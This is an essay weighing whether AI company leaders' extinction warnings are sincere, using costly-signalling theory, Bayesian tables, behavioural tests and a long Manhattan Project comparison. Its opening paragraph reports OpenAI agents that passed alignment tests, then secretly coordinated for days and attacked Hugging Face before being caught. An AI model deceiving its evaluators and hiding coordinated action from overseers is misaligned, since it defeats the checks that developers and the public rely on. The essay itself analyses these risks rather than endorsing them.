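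Kokotajlo argued that the companies could fail without noticing. He said the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, then coordinated in secret for days before OpenAI found out. If he is right, a safety researcher could do well by every measure the company uses and still assure people that a dangerous system is safe. According to Gioino, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk is, although Anthropic's chief executive and its head of alignment science had both given figures in public.

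### Christiano joins a board

Christiano took his seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. He had previously left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked on how to tell whether a model is a threat to its developers.

Christiano gave the same reason as the employees, that he could influence the company, but he has much more influence than they do. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought companies could do a great deal without waiting for anyone else, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about how well their precautions work. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee he sits on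 has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. He is one member among several, but he can vote on the kind of decision that Turner could only write to his boss about.

He also wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. Few people who read a headline about his appointment will see that statement, so OpenAI probably looks safer anyway. Joining did not stop him from publicly raising his estimates of the risk in November. But a committee member can only stop a release that comes before the committee, and the fast internal AI research he fears most could become dangerous before there is a product to release.

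### What the staff know about their leaders

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If so, their public warnings understate their concern, whereas one would expect a sales pitch to exaggerate it. Marks, who has longer experience with the subject, similarly wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Journalists at Axios said they had been talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

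If Coxon had heard executives laugh about extinction in private, he could have damaged them far more by reporting that. Turner, who told the council he felt ashamed of Hassabis, also supported Coxon's claim that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

The witnesses are still few and self-selected. Zeteo found nine people, including Coxon and Turner, who had publicly warned of the danger within about three days, while Anthropic alone has thousands of employees. Someone who thought the fears were silly had less reason to post, and might have looked callous contradicting a colleague's warning about the end of the world. Several of the nine were replying to Coxon or to one another, so their posts are not independent reports. Anthropic's most worried employees may also seek out its most worried executives.

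Marks's observation about seniority has another possible explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build safer AI, and they hired people who shared their fear of the technology. Senior staff there may be more afraid because they joined earlier, when the company attracted fewer people who simply wanted a good job. Their fear would still be genuine, but it would not be evidence that seeing secret models had frightened them.

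Executives may not speak freely to researchers either, since a leader who wants to keep his safety team has a reason to sound frightened in front of it. This seriously limits what can be inferred from what Coxon heard, though such an act would be hard to keep up for years among colleagues who study deception in AI.

The testimony also covers some leaders much better than others. It is strongest for Anthropic, because three people who worked there confirmed that the fear was real. Coxon thought many OpenAI staff had not taken in the stakes, but he did not say whether Altman was one of them. Turner's account of Hassabis concerns a military contract. None of these witnesses worked for Musk.

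Marks said frightened people keep building because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that less responsible developers are racing too. Coxon told Axios that inside Anthropic there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He was describing people who sincerely fear their rivals, but may fear them more than the evidence warrants because that fear gives them a reason to continue.

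## What conduct would tell the explanations apart?

The fear inside Anthropic that Coxon and his colleagues describe is evidence against pretence. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, because a leader can be afraid whether he reasons honestly about rivals, accepts a gamble or rationalizes. But leaders of these three kinds would act differently in some situations, and outsiders can watch what they do.

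### Acts that only a sincere leader would pay for

An employer can't see how productive a job applicant will be, and every applicant claims to be good. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how a diploma could distinguish good workers from poor ones even if they learned nothing useful in earning it. In his example, good workers produce 2 and poor workers produce 1. A unit of education costs a poor worker 1 and a good worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise his pay by 1, so he doesn't get the education. A good worker gets the same raise for 0.75, so she does, and the employer can tell the two apart.

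This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the employer asked for less, everybody would study, and if he asked for more, nobody would.

Conduct is a costly signal of a belief if it is a smaller sacrifice for someone who holds the belief than for someone who pretends to. A large sacrifice isn't enough. Spence pointed out that if studying were equally hard for everyone, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

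A signal can tell people apart even if it costs them all the same, as long as they benefit from it differently. A textbook chapter, *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, gives the condition as a net benefit that varies between the kinds of people who might send the signal. This fits AI companies better than a condition that requires costs to differ, since a delayed model loses the same sales whatever the chief executive believes.

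Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model costs a company $2 billion in sales and wins it trust from staff and lawmakers worth $1.5 billion. A leader who only pretends to worry would lose $0.5 billion by delaying, so he releases the model on time. A sincere leader would also pay $1 billion for the extra weeks of safety work, which makes the delay worth $2.5 billion to him, so he delays. The two leaders act differently only when the delay costs between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. Both would delay if it cost less, and even the sincere leader would release on time if it cost more, so a leader who refuses to make an enormous sacrifice may still be sincere.

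The same reasoning helps sort companies' environmental claims. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts a company that shuts down a coal boiler, which is expensive and which outsiders can check, with one that pledges to reach net zero emissions. Any company can easily make that pledge, just as any AI company can easily announce that safety comes first.

### Applying the idea to AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, brought costly signals into AI policy with its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*. It defined them as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. It applied four types, which the political scientist Kai Quek had set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

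- Tying hands: a company promises in public to test its models, and its reputation suffers if it doesn't.
- Sunk costs: a company pays at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Instalment costs: a company takes on expenses that come later, such as years of outside verification.
- Reducible costs: a company pays up front but can recover the money, for example by investing in AI whose workings people can understand.

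CSET's definition fits the first type best. A company that has built a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it later breaks its promises. Spence's condition still applies, so the laboratory is evidence of good faith only if a company that meant to break its promises wouldn't have built one.

The study's favourable example was Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable one. According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that an early version existed in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that Anthropic lost its lead in the market by waiting. The study's other example was the detailed account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published in 2023. Researchers praised it, but it did little to persuade people that OpenAI put safety first, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and its competitors had rushed to catch up. OpenAI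 had not meant that launch as a message about safety. Spence noted that a student need not think of herself as signalling either. An act that wasn't intended as proof can be better evidence because nobody designed it to impress.

Costly acts mislead when a pretender has more to gain from trust than a sincere person does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in examining how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive country would pay any sunk cost that kept its rivals quiet until it was strong enough to attack. In the example of the delayed model, suppose trust is worth $3 billion to the pretender because he plans to use it to avoid supervision. He would pay up to $3 billion for the delay, while the sincere leader would still pay only up to $2.5 billion, so if the delay cost $2.75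 billion, only the pretender would choose it.

Patell and Guest describe two other difficulties, which also apply to companies. Intentions can change, so what Amodei did in 2022 is weaker evidence of what he would do now. And a penalty that seems severe today may not matter to someone who has gained overwhelming power. They consider reducible costs more promising than most signals, and suggest that a country could put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. A company could do the same with its shares. The deposit would have to be worth more than what the company could gain by breaking its promise, which could be an enormous sum if it expected to build superintelligence first.

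### How far one act should change your mind

Conduct is evidence only to the extent that the explanations predict it differently. If a sincere leader and a pretender would both publish an essay about the dangers of AI, you can't tell from the essay which one wrote it. Karpf saw that readers who already thought Amodei was responsible took his September essay as responsible, while those who thought he was a huckster took it as "more hucksterdom".

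You can work out how much an act should change your mind by multiplying each explanation's earlier probability by the chance of the act if that explanation were true. Dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the new probabilities, which add up to 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you start with three equally likely explanations of a leader's warnings. He may be sincerely concerned and honest about his reasons for building, he may be afraid but rationalizing, or he may not mean the warnings. Then his company delays a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

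| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a delay if it is true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 50% |
| Rationalization | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 33% |
| Cheap talk | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 17% |

The delay makes sincerity three times as likely as cheap talk but doesn't change the probability of rationalization. The chances of no delay are 0.7 under sincerity, 0.8 under rationalization and 0.9 under cheap talk, so if the company had not delayed, the probabilities of the three explanations would have been 29%, 33% and 38%. On these numbers, a delay is fairly strong evidence and the absence of one is weak evidence, because most companies don't delay most models, whatever their leaders believe.

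The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began 80% sure that the warnings were cheap talk, and gave each of the other two explanations 10%, would still think so after the delay, but with only 62% confidence. A second delay would lower that confidence further, though by less than the first if the same publicity department had suggested both.

This method is weakest in the middle column, because anybody can choose chances that produce the answer they want. The best protection is to write the chances down before the company acts. Even then, outsiders often lack the facts to judge real cases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had decided to postpone training its next model. To put that decision in the table, you would need to know what Anthropic gave up by waiting and whether it would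 have started late anyway.

### Eight tests

The table below lists what each explanation predicts in eight situations. The predictions are judgements about what is typical, and several differ only in degree.

| Test | Honest reasoning about rivals | Acceptance of a gamble | Rationalization | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a loss alone | Yes, if it buys safety without helping a less careful rival | Yes, if waiting improves the odds enough | Small losses; sees why a large one would backfire | Only if the publicity repays it |
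| Accepting rules that others enforce | Seeks them, even if they hurt his company most | Accepts safety rules, opposes a permanent ban | Favours rules close to what his company already does | Praises rules in general, resists or reshapes binding ones |
| Talking to investors, regulators and staff | Describes the same danger to all | Describes the same danger and hopes to all | Describes the same danger to all | Changes the danger to suit the listener |
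| Naming in advance what would make him stop | Gives conditions that others can check | Gives conditions for waiting, few for giving up | Gives conditions that are vague or that he expects never to meet | Gives none, or none that others can check |
| Reaching a stop condition | Stops | Waits until the odds improve | Decides that the condition was badly written | Drops it quietly |
| Treatment of dissenters | Protects them and sometimes changes course | Listens about safety, ignores calls to give up | Listens, but nearly always finds an answer | Tolerates them until they cost money |
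| Disposal of wealth | Gives up money and control that might bias him | No clear prediction | Gives up money more easily than control | Keeps both, or makes pledges he can cancel |
| A rival drops out | Slows down or stops | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Finds a new reason to continue at the same speed | Continues and takes the rival's customers |

Accepting rules means little if the company can cancel them. Amodei compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks have supervisors because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of large fines. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority the evaluation group METR has over it. Inviting an evaluator in is still better evidence than refusing, but the company can end the arrangement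 whenever it likes.

Promises are easier to judge when they are turned into questions with definite answers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) did this for AI companies' promises to the US government. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", and the researchers checked whether each company empowered a team that it explicitly mentioned. But a company that wants a good score may find it easier to mention a team than to give it any power.

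Outsiders should be able to recognise when a stop condition has been met. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, recommended promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we will have these protections in place first", with a delay if the protections aren't ready. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it can reliably block such requests. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible is much harder to use, because the condition depends on what he believes.

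A leader is under pressure to change a rule when its condition for stopping is met and stopping would be expensive. By then he knows more than when he wrote the rule, and may have good reasons to think it was a mistake, but someone who is rationalizing will also find reasons that seem good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, therefore wants a much higher bar for changing rules in response to a pending event, and thinks companies must be willing to "endure some actual costs even when we now think it is dumb". Some outdated rules should still be changed, so it helps to look at who approved the change and whether the company proposed it before or after it knew which model the rule would delay.

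A single case of how a company treats a dissenter is hard to interpret. *Decoding Intentions*, which Helen Toner co-wrote while she sat on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic, a competitor. Futurism, relaying a *New York Times* report, says that Altman reprimanded her in an email because the study put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. A leader who cared only about the company's image would have written that email, but so might a sincere one who thought a director should raise criticism privately during an investigation. Knowing whether OpenAI changed anything the study criticised would be more revealing.

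You can also compare how much a leader fears AI with how strong a remedy he asks for. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years when he proposed laws requiring transparency first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law, so binding rules would probably come too late. This test is weak on its own, because a frightened leader may ask only for what he thinks lawmakers will accept. It becomes stronger if he keeps asking for the same modest rules once lawmakers are ready to do more.

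### Offers to stop if everyone stops

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing, and he answered, "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026, a blog post). The slowdown he proposed in July, coordinated through an American watchdog, also depended on the other companies taking part. According to Semafor, the companies would show the watchdog new models 30 days before launch. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China.

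An offer to pause if every rival does costs a company nothing unless the rivals accept. Suppose a year's pause would cost the company $50 billion and there is a 1% chance that every rival, including the Chinese ones, will agree. The expected cost of the offer is then $0.5 billion. A company that only pretended to want a pause would make the offer if it could gain $1.5 billion worth of trust.

A sincere leader would make the same offer. If he builds only because others would build anyway, he ought to be willing to stop when they do and unwilling to stop alone. The employees who signed July's letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gave this reason, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Critics replied that the signers were asking the government for something they could do themselves. The software executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted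 in The AI Daily Brief, paraphrased their request as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) makes the same point about the companies, which could in theory slow down at any time.

The critics are right that an offer to stop if everyone else does proves nothing, but that doesn't make it insincere. Leaders would be about equally likely to make the offer under each explanation, so under the method above it hardly changes the probabilities. A refusal would be far more informative, because a leader who wouldn't stop even if everyone else did can't be building only because of his rivals. Musk's remark that we probably shouldn't press a stop button comes close to such a refusal.

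A leader can make a conditional offer more believable by carrying out part of it before anyone accepts. He could let foreign inspectors into his own data centres, or stop for a month and promise to continue the pause if others join. He could also publish exact terms, so that people would notice if he added a new condition when the old ones were nearly met. Amodei's September plan already called for coordination with Beijing, so his condition about China is not a new one of this kind.

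### Sacrifices that pay for themselves

A company can lose sales by withholding a model and gain more from the attention. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at attacking computer systems. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. This may have been the careful choice, and it gave up any revenue from a public release, but people who read about it also learned that Anthropic could build a formidable model.

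In the earlier example, a delay that cost $2 billion separated the sincere leader from the pretender. If headlines about a model too dangerous to release brought in $1 billion of other business, the net cost would fall to $1 billion, and the pretender would delay too. So to judge a sacrifice, you have to subtract everything the company gained from it, which is difficult because some of the gains come years later.

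Small sacrifices have the same weakness. In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing down to 85. The wait may do some good, and the habit may be worth starting, but the delay is small enough that a company whose leader felt no fear could accept it too.

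Tests also become less reliable as people learn to exploit them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard a signal is to fake and how its meaning shifts when people have an incentive to send it. If customers and recruits begin to favour companies that delay models, companies will announce more delays, including some that were going to happen anyway.

### The person who has convinced himself

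Most of these tests work best at identifying a leader who only pretends to believe in the danger. A leader who rationalizes does believe in it, so he may accept costly delays, tell his investors what he tells his staff, and give away his money. He may even honour a stop condition, if he wrote it so that stopping would never require much sacrifice. From outside, he would look almost the same as an honest leader who had thought carefully about his rivals.

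Leaders' conduct should differ once the rival drops out. A leader who was honestly racing that rival would slow down or stop. A rationalizer, who wanted to build all along, would continue and give a new reason, such as that another rival is nearly as dangerous or that patients waiting for cures were always his main concern. A leader who openly accepts the gamble would also continue, but for a reason he had already given while he still had rivals. Because the change of reason distinguishes the rationalizer, it matters that leaders state their reasons now and say which of them would be enough on its own to keep them building.

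Perhaps no rival will ever drop out, but a milder version of the test is possible whenever a company pulls further ahead. Suppose its lead over the next company grows from two months to eight. An honest leader can spend up to six of those months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. A rationalizer will tend to feel that he needs all eight to be safe. An honest leader could also want a longer lead if he had new evidence that his rivals were speeding up, so the test is fair only if he says beforehand how long a lead he needs. Amodei has done something like this only for countries, by tying how far democracies can slow down to their lead over China.

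## What does the Manhattan Project show?

During the Second World War, American and British scientists built the atomic bomb, a weapon many of them dreaded, because they feared that Germany would build it first. Germany had practically given up on building a bomb by 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, but the Manhattan Project, the American programme that the British had joined, carried on and tested its first bomb that July.

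### The race against Germany

In 1938 two German scientists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt of the discovery's military importance. Albert Einstein signed the letter, which is dated 2 August 1939. An adviser delivered it in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee with $6,000 to spend, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The full-scale effort began on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

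German scientists doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, so Germany put the money into rockets instead, according to the magazine Nautilus. The Allies didn't know this, and for most of the Manhattan Project they were racing a programme that had almost stopped. In a remark quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

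Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the atomic bomb on his own in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. After Germany overran Poland that September, he started work on it in Liverpool. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the Allies could retaliate, so the Allies had to build one so that nobody would use one. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that this argument had allowed him to "still my conscience".

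Rotblat's later conduct suggests that he meant this, though it sounds like rationalization. He reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in January 1944. He saw how much work the bomb was taking the Americans and began to doubt that the Germans could build one. In March General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In October, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

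Rotblat suffered for leaving the project. Security officers showed Chadwick a file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat disproved the accusation, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. A box containing all his research notes disappeared on the journey. He then gave up his line of research and spent the rest of his career on medical physics. If Germany had been only an excuse for working on the bomb, he would have had no reason to accept any of this, so his departure is evidence that he had been sincere.

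### Why nearly everyone stayed

The museum describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. He wondered for decades why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. He reported their answers in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, part of which the museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*.

The most common reason scientists gave for staying on the Manhattan Project was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait even longer, because they believed a bomb that ended the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat said these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others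 decide how their work would be used.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, described the same curiosity in 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. He testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb, and that he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

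The scientists who stayed had a better defence than Rotblat's list suggests. Chadwick told Rotblat early that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but most people at Los Alamos heard much later. The project's scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. After that day nobody could claim to be racing Germany, but the first test was only ten weeks away and people were still dying in the Pacific. Scientists who wanted to end that war had had the same reason since Pearl Harbor and did not need a new one when Germany fell.

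The project's leaders were never thinking only of Germany. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because it expected the Japanese to learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reproduces Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation with the Under Secretary of War. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves also said that holding back would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

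By one test, Groves was not rationalizing, because he had a second reason before the first stopped applying and told people about it in private. But many of the scientists under him had joined because of Germany and didn't know his other reason. The same could happen at an AI company. If its staff are there to keep a less careful rival from winning, and its chief executive also wants the cures or the profits, nobody will notice that their motives differ until the rival drops out.

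According to Byers, Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told an interviewer shortly before his death that in the rush to finish the bomb he had forgotten to think about why he joined. This is simpler than rationalization, because he hadn't replaced his old reason with a new one. Such forgetting probably explains more about employees of AI companies than about their chief executives, whom journalists often ask for their reasons.

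Rotblat did not claim to be a better person than his colleagues. He said he had felt especially responsible because he had started the British work himself, and that he couldn't promise to act differently if a similar situation arose.

### What the dissenters asked for

The scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by 1945 and had time to discuss what would come next. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. On 11 June, a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what is now known as the Franck Report.

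Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that their main motive for building the bomb had been fear that Germany would build one and have no scruples about using it. They were now worried about an arms race, and expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for a treaty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the American one.

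The Franck Report also concluded that if no treaty was possible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could. A demonstration would show rivals that the bomb worked, and they would start racing in earnest. Until then they would be guessing, and the American lead would grow. The release of ChatGPT was a similar demonstration for Google.

The committee wanted a say in how the government introduced the bombs and didn't get one. It had not asked the government to stop building them. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but said they had no special competence in politics or war. The Army later inked out some of the committee's sentences. Oppenheimer came to regret the delay in seeking a treaty. Asked in 1965 about talks to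 stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after the first test.

Szilard then petitioned the President directly. His first version asked for a ban on any use of atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was dated 17 July and had 70 signatures, including his own. It asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published the terms it would impose on Japan and Japan had refused to surrender. The signers ranged from an assistant director of the laboratory to research assistants and a technician. Later lists in the Army's files sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many of them left the project.

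In the same month Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the laboratory, polled its scientists for Compton. About two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he covered voted, and Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 ballots:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
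| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb in public but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

In Daniels's poll, 85% chose something other than the most effective attack, but only 13% opposed all military use of the bomb. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague and could have meant dropping the bomb on a small military target with people in it. The poll did not include an option to halt the work.

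The dissent in Chicago therefore resembles the requests of worried AI staff. The signers of July's letter wanted a way to slow the work, not end it. Inside the Manhattan Project, hundreds of people discussed how to use the bomb, and one is known to have left because the project had lost its purpose. If AI follows the same pattern, the staff's fears will affect how companies release their systems much more than whether they build them.

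### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project's scientists also considered, to a lesser degree, whether their work could cause human extinction. According to the physicist Hans Bethe, Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley in 1942 what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread around the world.

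Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. He says in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who calculated it more thoroughly. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602.

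They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to a mass of hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. The reaction spreads only if the air gains more energy than it loses. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but only a bomb far bigger than any they were considering could have heated enough air to the temperatures where the margin was narrow.

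Enrico Fermi, another physicist on the project, joked about the idea by taking bets, hours before the first test, on whether the bomb would destroy the world. This displeased Groves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

The famous figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported him as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this hard to understand, because nothing in LA-602 resembles a probability or could produce one. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He also thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and insisted that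 ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Kent replies that Compton never corrected the story, though he had every reason to. Some later accounts change the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

### Three in a million and one in ten

Whatever the origin of the figure, Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, was reportedly willing to accept a three-in-a-million risk to everyone's lives. Amodei's and Musk's lowest estimate of the risk from AI, 10%, is about 33,000 times as high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so even Compton's limit implied an expected toll of about 7,000 deaths.

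The limit also restricted how much risk the fear of a rival could justify. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Suppose that stopping would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by 30 percentage points. Someone who weighed the two dangers and refused any extinction risk above three in a million would have to think Nazi rule at most a hundred-thousandth as bad as extinction. Compton probably never did that sum. He seems to have felt that there were some risks nobody should take, even to beat Hitler. Amodei and Musk have both estimated the risk from AI, but neither appears to have said how high it would have to be before he would rather lose to a rival.

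If a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a German bomb would do it as surely as an American one, so Compton's position made sense only if Germany would stop too. German physicists could have checked a calculation showing that any bomb would burn the atmosphere, and Hitler did not want that any more than Roosevelt did. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was plainly not delighted by the idea. Nobody has a similar calculation proving that superintelligence will escape control. If an AI leader could send one to Beijing, a treaty would be much easier to reach.

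The main difference between the two numbers is that ignition depended on how nitrogen behaves, which physicists could measure, whereas an estimate of AI risk also has to cover what companies and governments will do, and systems that nobody has built yet. The answer for ignition would be the same for every bomb of a given size. Physicists might still have overlooked something, but the first test largely settled that. Surviving one AI model is weak evidence that the next is safe, because the next may be able to do things that the last one couldn't. A laboratory's carefulness could not change the risk of igniting the air, but Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on carefulness making a difference.

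So a leader who says "10%" isn't reporting the result of a calculation like Konopinski's, and it seems Compton wasn't either. In May 2025 Max Tegmark and three students nevertheless proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark himself put it at about 90%. Any such figure, including Tegmark's, depends heavily on its assumptions. But a company that published one would have to show those assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them.

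Kent has a more practical proposal for dangerous physics experiments: agree on the acceptable risk in advance and include experts with no stake in the experiment in the debate. The Manhattan Project did badly by that standard, since the people who judged the danger were also building the bomb. They did at least investigate the danger and find a strong physical argument that it was not real. AI company leaders have also investigated the danger of their own work, and they still think it is real.

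### How AI leaders use the comparison, and where it breaks down

In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman said he hoped someone other than Google would build AI first, and asked whether his start-up incubator should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He meant it as a model for gathering the best people around one urgent goal. Four years later he echoed Oppenheimer's view that technology happens because it is possible. Neither comparison takes in the lesson of the German programme, which is that the race itself may not be real.

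That mistake is less likely today. The Allies had to guess at German progress from limited intelligence, while anyone can try a rival company's latest public model on the day it comes out. Companies are still uncertain about their rivals' unreleased models and about how determined China is to build superintelligence. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic concerns those questions. A company that justifies its work by pointing to rivals ought to keep checking the answers, but the Manhattan Project suggests that it may not. The project's scientists had strong reasons to ask whether Germany was still racing, yet Rotblat was almost alone in leaving after he learned that it was not.

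The bomb also could not act on its own. Rotblat's plan was to own one and never use it, which made sense because the danger was that others would have the weapon. Owning an AI system does not protect against losing control of it.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project also had less authority over it than the head of an AI company has over his company's work. Rotblat could leave Los Alamos but could not close it, and his departure did not delay the bomb. Only the government could stop the project, and the voters who chose that government did not know the project existed. The head of an AI company can stop his own company's work, so his position is closer to Groves's than to Rotblat's. Compton asked Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but asked Compton to show him "an agency through which it is possible to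 do more" for it than the United States. Each founder of a frontier company seems to feel much the same about his own firm, though he is neither fighting a war nor acting for an elected government.

Los Alamos paid salaries, and its scientists owned no share in the bomb. Nearly all of them stayed, so people can keep working on something they fear without the prospect of getting rich. AI companies offer that prospect too. In a 2015 email, Altman proposed that people who joined his project get "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. The Franck Report answered the argument that taxpayers would expect a return on the money already spent. Anthropic's investors also expect a return, and they can sell their shares if they don't get one.

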